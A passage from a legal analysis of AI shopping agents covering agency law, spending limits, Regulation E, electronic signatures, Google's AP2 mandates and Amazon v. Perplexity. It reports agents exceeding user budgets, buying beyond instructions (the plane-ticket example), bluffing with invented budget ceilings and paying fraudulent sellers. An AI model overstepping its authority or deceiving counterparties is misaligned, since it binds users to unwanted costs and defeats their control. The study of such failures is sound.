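However, a user who relies on a spending limit is saying that he never permitted the order, which can be true even if he knew about it within seconds. Ayres and Balkin work out their proposal mainly for defamation and copyright, where the issue is who should answer for harm. A duty of care does not tell a court how far a buyer's authority extends. They say that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with software, but it does not follow that he should get a higher one. He would get a higher one if a limit that the seller knew about protected the employer of a human buyer but not the user of an AI agent.

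Desai and Riedl also criticise Ayres and Balkin for describing programs as though they could be negligent or intend the consequences of their actions, but concede that the proposal ultimately places responsibility on people.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, combine an objective test with agency law. They argue that greater autonomy should usually shift risk towards the user, because he chose to delegate and often knows more about the system than the other side. In their experiment, two AI agents negotiated a simulated software licence in 100 sessions, one trying to keep costs low and the other to maximise revenue. Every session ended in agreement. The agents produced terms not in their instructions and bluffed, for example by inventing budget ceilings.

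A user who tells an agent to get the best available deal should therefore expect it to agree to terms he did not foresee, and it is reasonable to hold him to them. The experiment is less relevant to the wholesaler, because its negotiating agents had broad goals, while he had set a fixed limit. The case for making a user bear the risk of an agent's discretion is weaker when the user gave the agent no discretion.

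### Instructions that leave the limits unstated

Most users will be less precise than the wholesaler. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) considers a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting with $100,000. The instruction does not specify which platforms the agent may use, when it must ask for consent, or whether it may delegate work to other agents. If the agent signs a two-year warehouse lease, the user may be horrified, though storing goods is a normal part of retail.

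In an easier case, which Desai and Riedl take from researchers at OpenAI, a user asks an agent for ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys a plane ticket to Japan. The ticket might help achieve the goal, but no reasonable assistant would think they had permission to buy it. An agent that pursues only the literal goal can easily go beyond what its instructions imply.

Riedl and Desai note that circumstances can also change what a user would want. An agent told to buy groceries at the best price may find that bird flu has made eggs very expensive. It must either pay far more than usual or leave out a staple food, and the user has not indicated which he would prefer.

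The seller normally sees none of these instructions. Desai and Riedl criticise Kolt's account for concentrating on harm to the principal, when agency law also protects outsiders who deal with the agent. Vague instructions matter to those outsiders because they tend to bind the user. If the wholesaler had told his agent to "stock up for Christmas", a $100,000 order might have fallen within a reasonable reading of his words. The agent would then have had the equivalent of actual authority, and the wholesaler would probably owe the money on any of these views.

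### The same order with different facts

The table shows the likely result for the wholesaler when one fact changes. It uses the milder version of the tool view and assumes that $20 was a normal price.

| Fact | Software as a tool | Authority by analogy | Objective standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller never saw the limit | He owes $100,000 | He owes $100,000 if his own conduct made the agent seem authorised | He owes $100,000 |
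| The seller knew of the limit | He owes nothing, unless the order looked like a change of mind | The order does not bind him, at least above $10,000 | He owes nothing, unless a reasonable seller would have thought he had raised the limit |
| He knowingly kept and resold the goods | He owes $100,000 | He owes $100,000, because he ratified the order | He owes $100,000 |

It makes practical sense for users to bear the risk of hidden limits. Rasmusen (2004) argues that agency law should place the loss on whoever could have avoided it most easily. The wholesaler could have blocked the agent in software from spending more than $10,000, while the seller would have had to ask every customer about private instructions. Better technology could change this. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* describes protocols that can let a seller see the limits of a shopping agent's authority.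 Once checking takes a fraction of a second, a seller who ignores those limits will find it harder to argue that he acted reasonably.

When the seller knows of the limit, he can no longer reasonably believe that the agent has authority to exceed it. On the tool view, though, he could reply that the same person set the limit and sent the order, and that people are free to change their own limits. A court would then have to decide whether a tenfold increase looked like a new decision or a fault. The authority view avoids this difficulty because an agent cannot enlarge its own powers.

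It is less clear whether the wholesaler must still buy the 500 units he authorised. Patel discusses Indian legislation under which the answer depends on whether the authorised part can be separated from the rest. If it cannot, the principal need not accept any of the transaction. The wholesaler's order looks separable because each unit was priced at $20, but the seller could object that he offered that price only for a bulk purchase.

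A buyer who keeps the goods is usually bound by the order. If the wholesaler learns what happened and sells all 5,000 units, he has ratified the order, and he cannot keep the profitable part while rejecting the rest. The tool view leads to the same result through ordinary contract law, because a buyer who resells goods is treating them as his own. He would have a better defence if another automated system had unloaded the stock and listed it for sale before any person noticed, because ratification requires knowledge.

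Patel also worries that ratification lets the user decide later whether to accept an AI agent's unauthorised deal, which leaves the other business unsure whether the deal will stand. American law gives the seller some protection, because the user cannot ratify once the seller has withdrawn. The wholesaler therefore risks losing the deal if it waits to see whether the price of the goods rises.

### Payments from a consumer's bank account

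When an AI agent pays from a consumer's bank account, the consumer may have a dispute with the bank as well as the seller. In the United States, Regulation E limits what a consumer can lose through an unauthorised electronic transfer. A consumer who reports a lost card within two business days, for example, normally loses no more than $50. The regulation covers only consumer accounts, so it would not help the wholesaler with his business account.

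An unauthorised transfer, in the definition quoted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021), is one that a person other than the consumer initiates "without actual authority" and from which the consumer receives no benefit. The definition excludes a transfer by anyone to whom the consumer gave the access device, which can be a card, a code or any other means of access to the account. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *12 C.F.R. Part 205—Electronic Fund Transfers (Regulation E)*, the exclusion applies unless the consumer has notified the bank that that person is no longer authorised to make transfers.

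Suppose a woman gives a shopping agent her online banking login and tells it to spend no more than $200, but it spends $2,000 on a sofa. She will say that the agent had no actual authority to spend that much. The bank can argue that the agent is only a tool, so she made the payment herself and no "person other than the consumer" was involved. If the provider made the payment, the bank can argue that she furnished the login it used. The bank can also argue that she benefited if the sofa arrived.

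The regulation's official commentary (*12 C.F.R. Supplement I to Part 205—Official Staff Interpretations*) covers a consumer who gives a family member or other person an access device and authority to make transfers. If that person exceeds the authority, the consumer is fully liable until she tells the bank that his transfers are no longer authorised. So if the seller knew about the $200 limit, it could defeat his claim, yet give her no right to a refund from her bank. To protect herself against later payments, she would have to notify the bank, because changing the agent's settings or complaining to its provider is not enough.

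Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* explains that an agreement with a bank cannot make a consumer liable for more than Regulation E allows. This rule gives the owner of the sofa little help, because the bank argues that her payment was authorised.

The consumer has a better case if a criminal hijacks the agent and makes it send him money. He is not the consumer, he had no authority, and she never gave him her login. Since 2021 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the regulator responsible for Regulation E, has also treated a transfer as unauthorised when a fraudster tricks a consumer into revealing her login and then uses it. But a criminal who manipulates an agent may never obtain the login, and the bank could still argue that the payment came from the agent, which did have her login because she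 provided it.

The provider might owe the user duties of its own. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* explain that a "financial institution" includes a company that issues an access device and agrees with a consumer to provide electronic transfer services. A provider that issues its users a payment credential may fit that description, but one that only stores a user's bank login probably does not.

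None of this guidance was written with AI agents in mind, and the CFPB does not appear to have issued any about them in 2026. State of AI, an anonymous website, reported that year that no court or regulator had decided whether the exclusion for furnished access devices covers AI agents. *AI in banking*, a page by the banking software company Backbase, also calls the question unresolved. A proposed amendment on file with the House Rules Committee (2026) would replace the existing term with "unauthorized or fraudulently induced electronic fund transfer". Judging by that wording, it would help victims of fraud more than consumers whose agents spent too much.

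## Signatures and recorded mandates

For an order of this size, the seller may need the wholesaler's signature as well as his agreement. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, a court will generally not enforce a sale of goods for $500 or more without a written record signed by the buyer or someone authorised to act for him. The buyer cannot rely on this rule for goods he has received and accepted, or if he ignores a seller's written confirmation for ten days. But the rule matters if the wholesaler cancels at once, while the 5,000 units are still in the seller's warehouse. His agent, not a person at his company, put the name on the order.

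### The intent to sign

Section 2(8) of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act defines an electronic signature as a sound, symbol or process that a person attaches to or logically associates with a record and adopts "with the intent to sign the record". A typed name, a click on a button or a cryptographic code can be a signature, but a name typed only to identify the person is not. New York's statute, which the New York Appellate Digest (2021) quotes, uses nearly the same definition.

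Intent is harder to find when someone sets up a machine once and it then adds his name to every document. In *Parma Tile Mosaic & Marble Co. v. Short* (1996), a tile supplier hesitated to sell a large quantity to a subcontractor unless someone guaranteed payment. The general contractor, MRLS, faxed the supplier a document that the supplier took to be a guaranty. MRLS had programmed its fax machine to print "MRLS Construction" at the top of every page. New York requires a signed writing for a promise to pay someone else's debt, and the supplier argued that the heading was the signature. The New York Court of Appeals held that it was not, and that MRLS owed nothing for the tiles. The machine printed the heading on every page whatever the document was, so programming it did not show an intent to authenticate this one.

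An English court reached the opposite result in *Neocleous & Anor v Rees* (2019), a case between neighbours on Lake Windermere. Their solicitors had settled a right-of-way dispute by email, agreeing that Ms Rees would sell a small landing plot for £175,000. In England both sides must sign a contract for the sale of land, personally or through someone acting for them. Rees's solicitor had typed "Many thanks" at the end of his email, and his firm's software had added his name, job title and contact details underneath. By the trial, Rees argued only that this footer was not a signature.

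The County Court at Manchester held that a solicitor's email footer counted as his signature for a property contract. According to Mondaq's *email footers proceed with caution*, the footer was there only because someone had deliberately set it up in the email program, and by typing "Many thanks" the solicitor showed that he was relying on it to sign off his name. Legal Futures' *E-mail footer counted as signature for property contract* reports that the judge found "a clear intention" to authenticate the email.

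Both courts looked for an intent to authenticate, and the facts explain much of the difference in outcome. The solicitor wrote the email himself and accepted in cross-examination that "Many thanks" gave his authority to it. MRLS added no such words to its fax. But the English judge, whose judgment does not bind other courts, also gave some weight to the decision to set up the footer, while the New York court held that programming a machine was not enough by itself.

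New York has since relaxed its requirements for signing by email. In *Matter of Philadelphia Ins. Indem. Co. v Kendall* (2021), an appeals court held that a lawyer who presses "send" to make or accept a settlement offer need not type his name if the account identifies him. The New York State Bar Association's article *Hitting 'Send' May a Settlement Make* describes this as a departure from the court's earlier decisions.

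An AI buying agent puts the buyer's name on an order only to place it, whereas a fax machine prints the same heading on everything it sends. The wholesaler's order therefore differs from the MRLS fax, even though no person pressed "send" on the order. Someone who sets up software to place orders presumably intends the name to authenticate them. The official comment's example of the computer that orders stock supports this view. The wholesaler's best reply is that he intended to sign only orders up to $10,000.

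The New York statute in *Parma Tile* also accepts the signature of a "lawful agent", but a program cannot be a legal agent. The seller can therefore rely on the mark only if it counts as the wholesaler's own signature.

### Signatures and seals in the European Union

Under the EU's eIDAS Regulation of 2014, only a natural person can create an electronic signature. A company or other legal person instead creates an electronic seal, which shows where a document came from and that nobody has altered it since.

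A "qualified" electronic signature, the most secure grade, has the same legal effect as a handwritten one. A qualified seal only creates a presumption that the document is intact and came from the company named in the seal.

Seals suit automated systems because a company's server can seal thousands of invoices a day without an employee looking at any of them. A French wholesale company could have its AI agent seal every order, and sellers could then easily prove where the orders came from, but they might still have to prove that the company had agreed to buy. A seal may not be enough if national law requires a signature on a particular kind of contract, since the Regulation leaves rules about the form of contracts to other law, as the County Court at Manchester noted. Sole traders cannot create seals because they are natural persons.

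### Acts the law reserves to a person

A clerk can sign an ordinary purchase order for the wholesaler. Other documents require a particular person to act, and they fall under the exception in California's agency statute for acts that require the principal's personal attention.

Wills are the clearest example. In most American states, the person making a will must sign it or direct another individual to sign it in his presence, and witnesses must confirm what he did. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act does not apply to wills. Some states now accept electronic wills under other statutes, but these also require him to sign or to direct someone present to sign. The formalities exist because nobody can ask him what he wanted after he dies. If an AI agent drafts and signs a will while he is asleep, the document has no effect as a will, even if it matches his wishes.

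In a sworn statement, a witness gives his own account of what he knows and risks prosecution if he lies. A lawyer or software may draft the statement, but the witness must adopt it as his own. An AI agent cannot swear it for him because it did not see the events and no prosecutor can charge it with perjury.

The rules for court filings are less absolute. In American federal civil cases, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign each filing, or the party himself if he has no lawyer. By presenting the filing to the court, that person certifies that he has made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. A filing that he authorises through his electronic account, with his name on it, counts as signed, so an AI agent could submit it for him. But he cannot delegate the certification, and the court can punish him if the agent files a brief that he never read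 and that cites invented cases.

### Recording what the user permitted

Ordering stock requires no personal act of this kind, so the practical difficulty is proof. The wholesaler says his limit was $10,000, but the only evidence may be a settings page on the provider's servers. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that companies keep logs of what an agent did and why, which could help show that a user authorised a purchase. However, a provider that creates the log may have an interest in what it shows. A mandate is better evidence if the user signs it before the agent acts and the other side can check it without trusting the agent.

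South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, proposed a way of doing this with OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. These are established protocols that people use when they log in to one service through another, or let a calendar app read their flight bookings. The proposal has three digital tokens:

- The user logs in with an identity provider, which issues an ID token that identifies him.
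- He registers the agent there, and it receives a token with its own identifier and, if useful, a description of its abilities and limitations.
- He signs a delegation token, which refers to the other two and sets out what the agent may do and until when.

A seller who receives the delegation token can check that the user and the agent are the ones named, that the user signed it, and that it has not expired.

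South and colleagues enforce the limits with structured rules rather than plain English. An AI model translates the user's words into a rule, the user reviews it, and conventional software applies it. Plain English is less reliable because systems can interpret a phrase such as "sensitive data" differently, and an attacker may trick a model into ignoring an instruction. In their example, a user lets an agent into the folders for one project but not those with financial information, and the model turns this into a list of named folders. The method works best for things that a user can list or count, such as a limit of $10,000. An instruction to buy sensibly is harder to express as a rule.

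### A signed mandate in Google's protocol

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, each purchase involves two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and from whom, and goes to the seller. The payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay and by what means, and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Older descriptions of AP2 use the names Intent Mandate and Cart Mandate.

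If the user is present, he approves the finished purchase himself. If he wants the agent to buy in his absence, AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* sets out these steps:

1. The agent drafts both mandates in "open" form, with limits but no particular purchase.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on conventional software with no AI model involved, shows them to the user. He confirms, for instance with a fingerprint, and the surface signs both mandates with his key.
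3. The agent puts together an order, and the seller signs the resulting checkout, which lists the items and the price.
4. The agent prepares "closed" versions of both mandates for that exact checkout and signs them with its own key.
5. It sends the open and closed payment mandates to the credential provider, the company that supplies the means of payment. If the payment is within the user's limits, the credential provider issues a payment token.
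6. The agent sends the token and both versions of the checkout mandate to the seller. The seller checks that the order matches the one it signed, and that the user allowed those items and that seller.
7. The seller's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order and takes the payment. The agent receives signed receipts.

In the documentation's example, a user allows an agent to spend up to $200 on one pair of limited-edition trainers from one shop, and the agent buys them for $199. The open mandates expire after an hour. They also include the agent's public key, so a thief who copied the mandates could not use them without the matching secret key. AP2 requires all these checks to run in conventional code, even at a company that otherwise uses AI, because it treats an AI agent as a potential attacker.

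### The wholesaler's limit as a mandate

The wholesaler could put his limit in the payment mandate by naming the sellers he is willing to use and setting a maximum of $10,000. When the agent tries to buy 5,000 units, the closed payment mandate is for $100,000. The credential provider compares the two amounts and returns an error instead of a payment token, so the agent cannot complete the purchase. The credential provider can then ask the wholesaler to approve the larger order in person.

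This check does not involve the seller. The spending cap is in the payment mandate, and to protect privacy, AP2 has the agent show each company only the limits that company needs to check. The seller may therefore never learn of the cap, in which case the cap cannot prevent apparent authority. The seller would have caught the error itself if the wholesaler had also fixed the quantity at 500 units in the checkout mandate.

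The $10,000 maximum also applies to each payment separately. If the wholesaler signs a mandate for repeated use, the agent could place ten orders of $10,000 unless he sets a total budget as well, which is a separate entry in AP2.

The mandate also controls only payments made through the protocol, and contracts can be made in other ways. Wholesalers often buy on credit. If the agent emails its order and the seller's agent accepts, with payment due in 30 days, no credential provider checks anything and the limit is once again a private instruction. The wholesaler would be in a better position if this seller normally insisted on a mandate, because he could then argue that it was unreasonable for the seller to ship $100,000 of goods without one.

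### What a mandate leaves unproved

A mandate that passes its checks is strong evidence that someone approved certain limits with a certain key. The key may not be the user's, because AP2 also allows the provider to sign with its own key after the user approves. The record then shows only that the provider vouches for the user's approval, which is weaker evidence if the user's dispute is with the provider. If an employee approved the mandate with a fingerprint, the fingerprint does not show that the company had authorized her to spend $10,000.

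The signature also does not show that the user understood what he approved. The agent drafts the mandate from its interpretation of the conversation, so the text he signs can contain a misunderstanding. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people who receive many requests for approval grant them without reading. Having misunderstood or not read the mandate will rarely help the user against a seller, because contract law generally holds people to what they sign whether or not they read it. It may help him against a provider whose screen was misleading.

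Finally, a purchase can be within every limit and still be bad. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection, includes a genuine seller that charges 30% more than its listed price. Identity checks don't catch this overcharging, and an inflated total of $9,900 would also pass the wholesaler's spending cap. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), where AI models ran a simulated online business, every model spent part of its purchasing budget with fraudulent suppliers. Defective goods accounted for 53.4% of the money those suppliers received.

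### How often agents break their limits

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine AI models bargain with one another over 50 real products drawn from electronics, vehicles and property. Each buyer had a budget and an instruction to reject any price above it. The budgets ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's estimated cost. Depending on the model, buyers went over budget at rates from 0.36% to 11.76%, and the small model Qwen2.5-7B had the highest rate. Buyers overspent only when the budget was below the retail price, where the right decision was sometimes to buy nothing.

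Larger budgets led the buyers to bargain less, and some paid more than the retail price, often after revealing their budget to the seller. Telling the seller about his limit therefore improves the wholesaler's legal position, but it may also raise the price he pays.

Those models are now old. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, November 2026) reports on 12 newer ones. Each model carried out 80 tasks in which it bought information from simulated sellers with small amounts of real digital currency and then had to submit an expense report. Software compared the payments with the sellers' quotes. In the 27 tasks that centred on a tight budget, the models succeeded in 304 of 324 runs (93.8%). Three models, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, passed 79 of the 80 tasks with no payment or budget errors. The researchers sorted all 175 failures by main cause, and going over budget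 was not among the categories.

Dishonest sellers caused most of the failures. In the 26 tasks built around them, the success rate fell to 65.7%. When a seller asked for a second payment for something the agent had already bought, the agents paid again in 52 of 108 cases.

One example also shows how hard it is to define a good purchase. Two models each had $0.024 to spend, and a seller asked each of them to pay another $0.001 for a document it already had. Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid, spent $0.013 and failed the task. Claude Opus 5.5 refused, bought the document from another seller for $0.010, spent $0.022 in total and passed. A spending cap would have allowed both models' purchases, and the model that failed spent less.

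Chen and colleagues ran each task only once per model, with tiny sums, and they work for the company whose gateway they used to run the models. But a separate study, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), also found large differences between models in 9,840 simulated negotiations between buyers and suppliers. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest. A wholesaler with a good model may therefore seldom need a hard limit on spending, but setting one takes little effort, and a single failure could cost him $90,000.

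### Agreeing in advance who bears an unexpected order

Businesses that trade regularly can settle much of this by contract. The draft terms that Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner prepared for the European Law Institute in May 2026 start from the rule that each party bears the legal effects of what its own automated system does. In countries that have enacted the Model Law on Automated Contracting, the terms could serve as the agreed procedure under article 7.

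The parties first choose which systems the terms cover. They can list particular systems, set technical or functional requirements, or accept any suitable system. If a buyer uses a system that does not qualify, the contract can leave the consequences to general law or treat the use as a breach. It can also hold the buyer to the order and require him to compensate the seller for any loss. A list would need frequent updates, because providers often replace their models.

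The parties can also define an "unexpected outcome" as an action outside the limits in the contract, an action they could not reasonably have expected, or an action outside the limits the user set in his own system. The wholesaler's order would meet the first definition if the contract included his $10,000 limit. A definition based on the user's settings is riskier for the seller, who may not be able to see them. The draft reduces that risk with a clause in which each party promises that its settings match the contract.

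The terms then offer four ways to deal with an unexpected outcome. The table applies them to the $100,000 order, assuming it meets the definition the parties chose.

| Option | Effect on the wholesaler |
|---|---|
| A | The order does not bind him |
| B | He must object promptly, and he escapes the order only if the seller agrees |
| C | The order does not bind him, and he must promptly notify the seller, but he may choose to accept it instead |
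| D | The order does not bind him if he promptly notifies the seller, but it does if he fails to |

Option B gives the wholesaler little protection, because a seller with a profitable sale has no reason to release him. Option C is generous to him, because he can accept the order if the market price has risen and reject it if it has fallen. The clause also does not specify what happens if he gives no notice. Option D is probably the fairest for regular trade, since the buyer can get out of an order caused by a real malfunction and the seller soon knows whether to ship. The parties would do well to replace "promptly" with a number of hours.

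These terms would not bind the wholesaler's bank or the provider of his agent. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner also note that consumer contracts would need different wording because of the rules on unfair terms.

The wholesaler and the seller could go further and agree that an order binds the wholesaler only if a signed mandate covers it. He would have to disclose his spending cap, which could weaken his bargaining position. In return, the seller would have to check the cap before accepting an order, and could not claim payment for 5,000 units under a mandate for $10,000.

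## Whether the other side must accept an agent

Some sellers object to dealing with AI agents. They can turn down an agent's order, because an order is only an offer until the seller accepts it, and a business can usually choose its customers, within limits such as discrimination law. But most online shops accept orders automatically and cannot easily tell whether a person or a program placed them.

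### Agreeing to deal electronically

Section 5 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act limits the act to transactions that each party has agreed to conduct electronically. A court can infer that agreement from the circumstances, including what the parties did. In one example from the official comment, a woman who orders books from an online shop has agreed to receive messages about that order electronically. In another, a man who hands out a business card with an email address has probably agreed to do business by email, but only the kind of business the card indicates.

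A company that runs an online shop has plainly agreed to sell electronically, but it is less clear whether it has also agreed to sell to AI agents. The act defines "electronic" by the technology involved and expressly allows contracts between electronic agents, which suggests that a party who agrees to deal electronically also agrees to deal with software. The business card example supports the opposite view, since it limits consent to what an outsider could reasonably infer. If a checkout page has a notice refusing orders from AI agents, nobody could infer that the shop agreed to accept them. Without such a notice, the argument that the shop did agree is better, and it is very strong against the wholesaler's seller, which used an AI agent itself.

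Even if the seller won this argument, the sale would not be void for that reason. If section 5 is not satisfied, the act does not apply, but E-SIGN and ordinary contract law still do, and a seller that took the money and shipped the goods has made a contract by its conduct.

Section 5 also allows a party that has agreed to one electronic transaction to refuse to conduct others that way, and no contract can remove this right. A seller could accept an AI agent's order on Monday and insist on paper on Tuesday. But the right concerns electronic dealing in general, so a seller that accepts online orders but wants a human to place them has to say so in its terms.

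### Whether an agent's click accepts a website's terms

American courts generally enforce a website's terms if the visitor had reasonably conspicuous notice of them and clearly showed agreement, for example by clicking a button. Judges look at the notice's type size, colour and position on the page. These tests assume a human reader, so they are awkward to apply to software that reads the page's underlying text.

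The rules of attribution mostly settle whether a user is bound by terms his agent accepts. Under those rules, the agent's click is the user's act, even if he never saw the terms. A user who sends an agent to buy shoes has presumably also permitted the usual steps in buying them, including accepting standard terms.

In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), Verio used software to query Register.com's database of domain-name owners every day to find customers. Each answer came with terms that prohibited using the data for mass marketing. Verio argued that it had never agreed to the terms because they appeared only after it had received the data. The federal appeals court in New York held Verio to them because it knew about them from earlier queries and kept sending more. Since the people at Verio knew about the terms, the case doesn't settle whether a shop's terms bind a shopper who never sees them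 and whose agent is visiting for the first time.

For that shopper, a court could sensibly ask whether a person making the same purchase would have had adequate notice. This would prevent a seller from hiding a term in text that only software reads. Under the American Restatement of Contracts, a standard term is also not part of the contract if the seller had reason to believe that the customer would have refused the deal had he known about the term. An arbitration clause would often pass that test, but a clause adding a $50 monthly subscription probably would not.

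A website's term barring AI agents raises a puzzle if only an agent ever clicked "I agree". To enforce the term, the website must argue that the agent's click bound the user, even though the term bars agents from dealing with the site at all. The puzzle does not arise if the user personally accepted the terms when opening the account, as Amazon's customers normally do.

### How Comet shops on Amazon

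The leading case on unwelcome agents concerns Comet, a web browser that the AI company Perplexity released in 2025. Comet runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional AI assistant. In the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, set out how the assistant shops:

1. The user asks the assistant to find an item on Amazon.
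2. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The assistant follows them in the browser, which exchanges pages with Amazon from the user's computer.

Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. For this point, the court relied on a description in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), filed for a digital rights group and others in support of Perplexity.

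Before the launch, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed to use Amazon's store, and repeated this afterwards. A browser normally identifies itself with a "user-agent string", a short text sent with each request. Perplexity chose not to use a string showing that the assistant was active, although such a string would have allowed Amazon to block the assistant. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity deliberately changed the string after an early block succeeded.

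Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. According to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025), Amazon also alleged in its complaint that Perplexity's failure to disclose the agent breached Amazon's terms of service.

On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending, though she had indicated that the decision was close. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. She barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had obtained, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). The Ninth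 Circuit put the order on hold before it took effect, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that month.

### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

Judge Chesney had relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a website that showed a person's contacts from several social networks on one page. One of its promotions caused Facebook messages to go to its users' friends. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop. Power carried on, and the court held it liable under the CFAA.

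Power's users had given it permission, but the court held that their permission was not enough once Facebook had refused. The court compared Power to a man who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and visits the bank carrying a shotgun. If the bank throws him out, the key does not give him the right to come back. The court also held that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA.

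Amazon argued that Perplexity was in the same position because Perplexity's servers directed each step. Perplexity compared itself with Apple. When Apple's Safari browser fills in a customer's address at checkout, no one thinks Apple has accessed the shop's computers.

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit sided with Perplexity and cancelled the injunction. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" as meaning a person. Judge Smith wrote that the assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Accessing a computer means entering it, and the court held that the user had entered Amazon's computers with the assistant's help. Perplexity did not enter them merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. The California claim failed for the same reason, because liability under that statute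 also depends on which person accesses the computer or causes the access.

In *Power Ventures*, the 2016 court assumed, without discussing it, that Power accessed Facebook's servers, and spent most of its analysis on authorisation. The 2026 court distinguished the case on access and did not reach authorisation. It therefore did not decide whether a user's permission is enough when the platform has refused. *Power Ventures* still stands on that question, which matters for other agents.

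The distinction between the cases is narrow. According to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, Power's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's machine. If Perplexity ran the same assistant in a browser on its own servers and logged in to Amazon from there, the shopper would notice little difference, but Amazon would have a much better claim. Another firm, WSGR, advises companies to avoid direct connections between their computers and the websites their agents use. That is sound legal advice, but it means that liability may depend on how the software connects to a website, which has little to do with whether it harms anyone.

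The court found further support in the rule of lenity, under which judges read an ambiguous criminal statute in favour of the accused. The CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, and on Amazon's reading, a customer who used Comet might have been guilty of helping Perplexity gain unauthorised access.

Amazon's evidence of harm was also weak. Its witnesses said the assistant might not choose the best price or delivery option. The judges thought this harm was too abstract, partly because customers had chosen to use the assistant. Amazon's expert gave only one example of a security risk involving a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon.

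Judge Smith stressed that the ruling was narrow, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." He left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, and whether a provider with more control over its agent might itself gain access to a website. The appeal concerned only a temporary order, so the court was estimating Amazon's chance of success on the evidence so far.

The ruling fits the view that an AI agent is its user's tool. A court that treats the user as the one who enters the shop will probably also treat him as the one who places the order, but that does not mean the shop must serve him.

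On 18 August, Amazon asked for a rehearing by a larger panel of the court, according to FindLaw (2026). Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported that Amazon called the assistant "uniquely reckless". The court turned Amazon down on 10 September, leaving the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case continues in the district court.

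### Terms that bar agents

In a footnote, the Ninth Circuit wrote that its ruling does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through private terms of service for its users. Ten days after losing its bid for a rehearing, Amazon used such terms to regulate a different agent's access.

*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta launched Muse, an AI assistant that could shop on Amazon, and declined Amazon's request to remove the store from it. Amazon began blocking Muse on the evening of 20 September. Customers who sent it to shop saw a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". According to Amazon, Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said in its launch announcement that Muse could not see passwords or payment methods, which went into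 secure storage.

Amazon had few other options. Many websites use a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors which pages to avoid, but its rules identify programs by name. *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* (Manic, 2026) points out that Muse gave no name that the file could list. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon also planned to block the shopping agents of Google and OpenAI.

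On 21 September Amazon also filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. Constantin reports that it accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the disputed statement is about how Comet communicates with Amazon, it could matter a great deal, because the August ruling depends on the finding that Perplexity's servers had no direct contact with Amazon's.

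A term that bars agents doesn't necessarily make their orders invalid. Suppose a customer accepts such a term, sends an agent anyway, and the shop's system takes the order, charges his card and dispatches a kettle. He has broken his promise, but both sides have done everything a sale requires, so the sale stands. Like the landowner who promised not to sell to a neighbour, he had the power to make the sale but not the permission. The shop would be better protected if its terms said that it does not accept orders from AI agents and may cancel any that its system takes by mistake. Even then, it would have trouble cancelling months later, after treating the sale as valid.

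The shop has limited remedies for the broken promise. It could sue for damages, but it would struggle to show that it lost anything by selling a kettle at its normal price. Threatening to close the customer's account is more practical, and raises separate questions about penalties. Blocking agents by technical means is the most effective response, and a private shop can usually do this without a court's permission.

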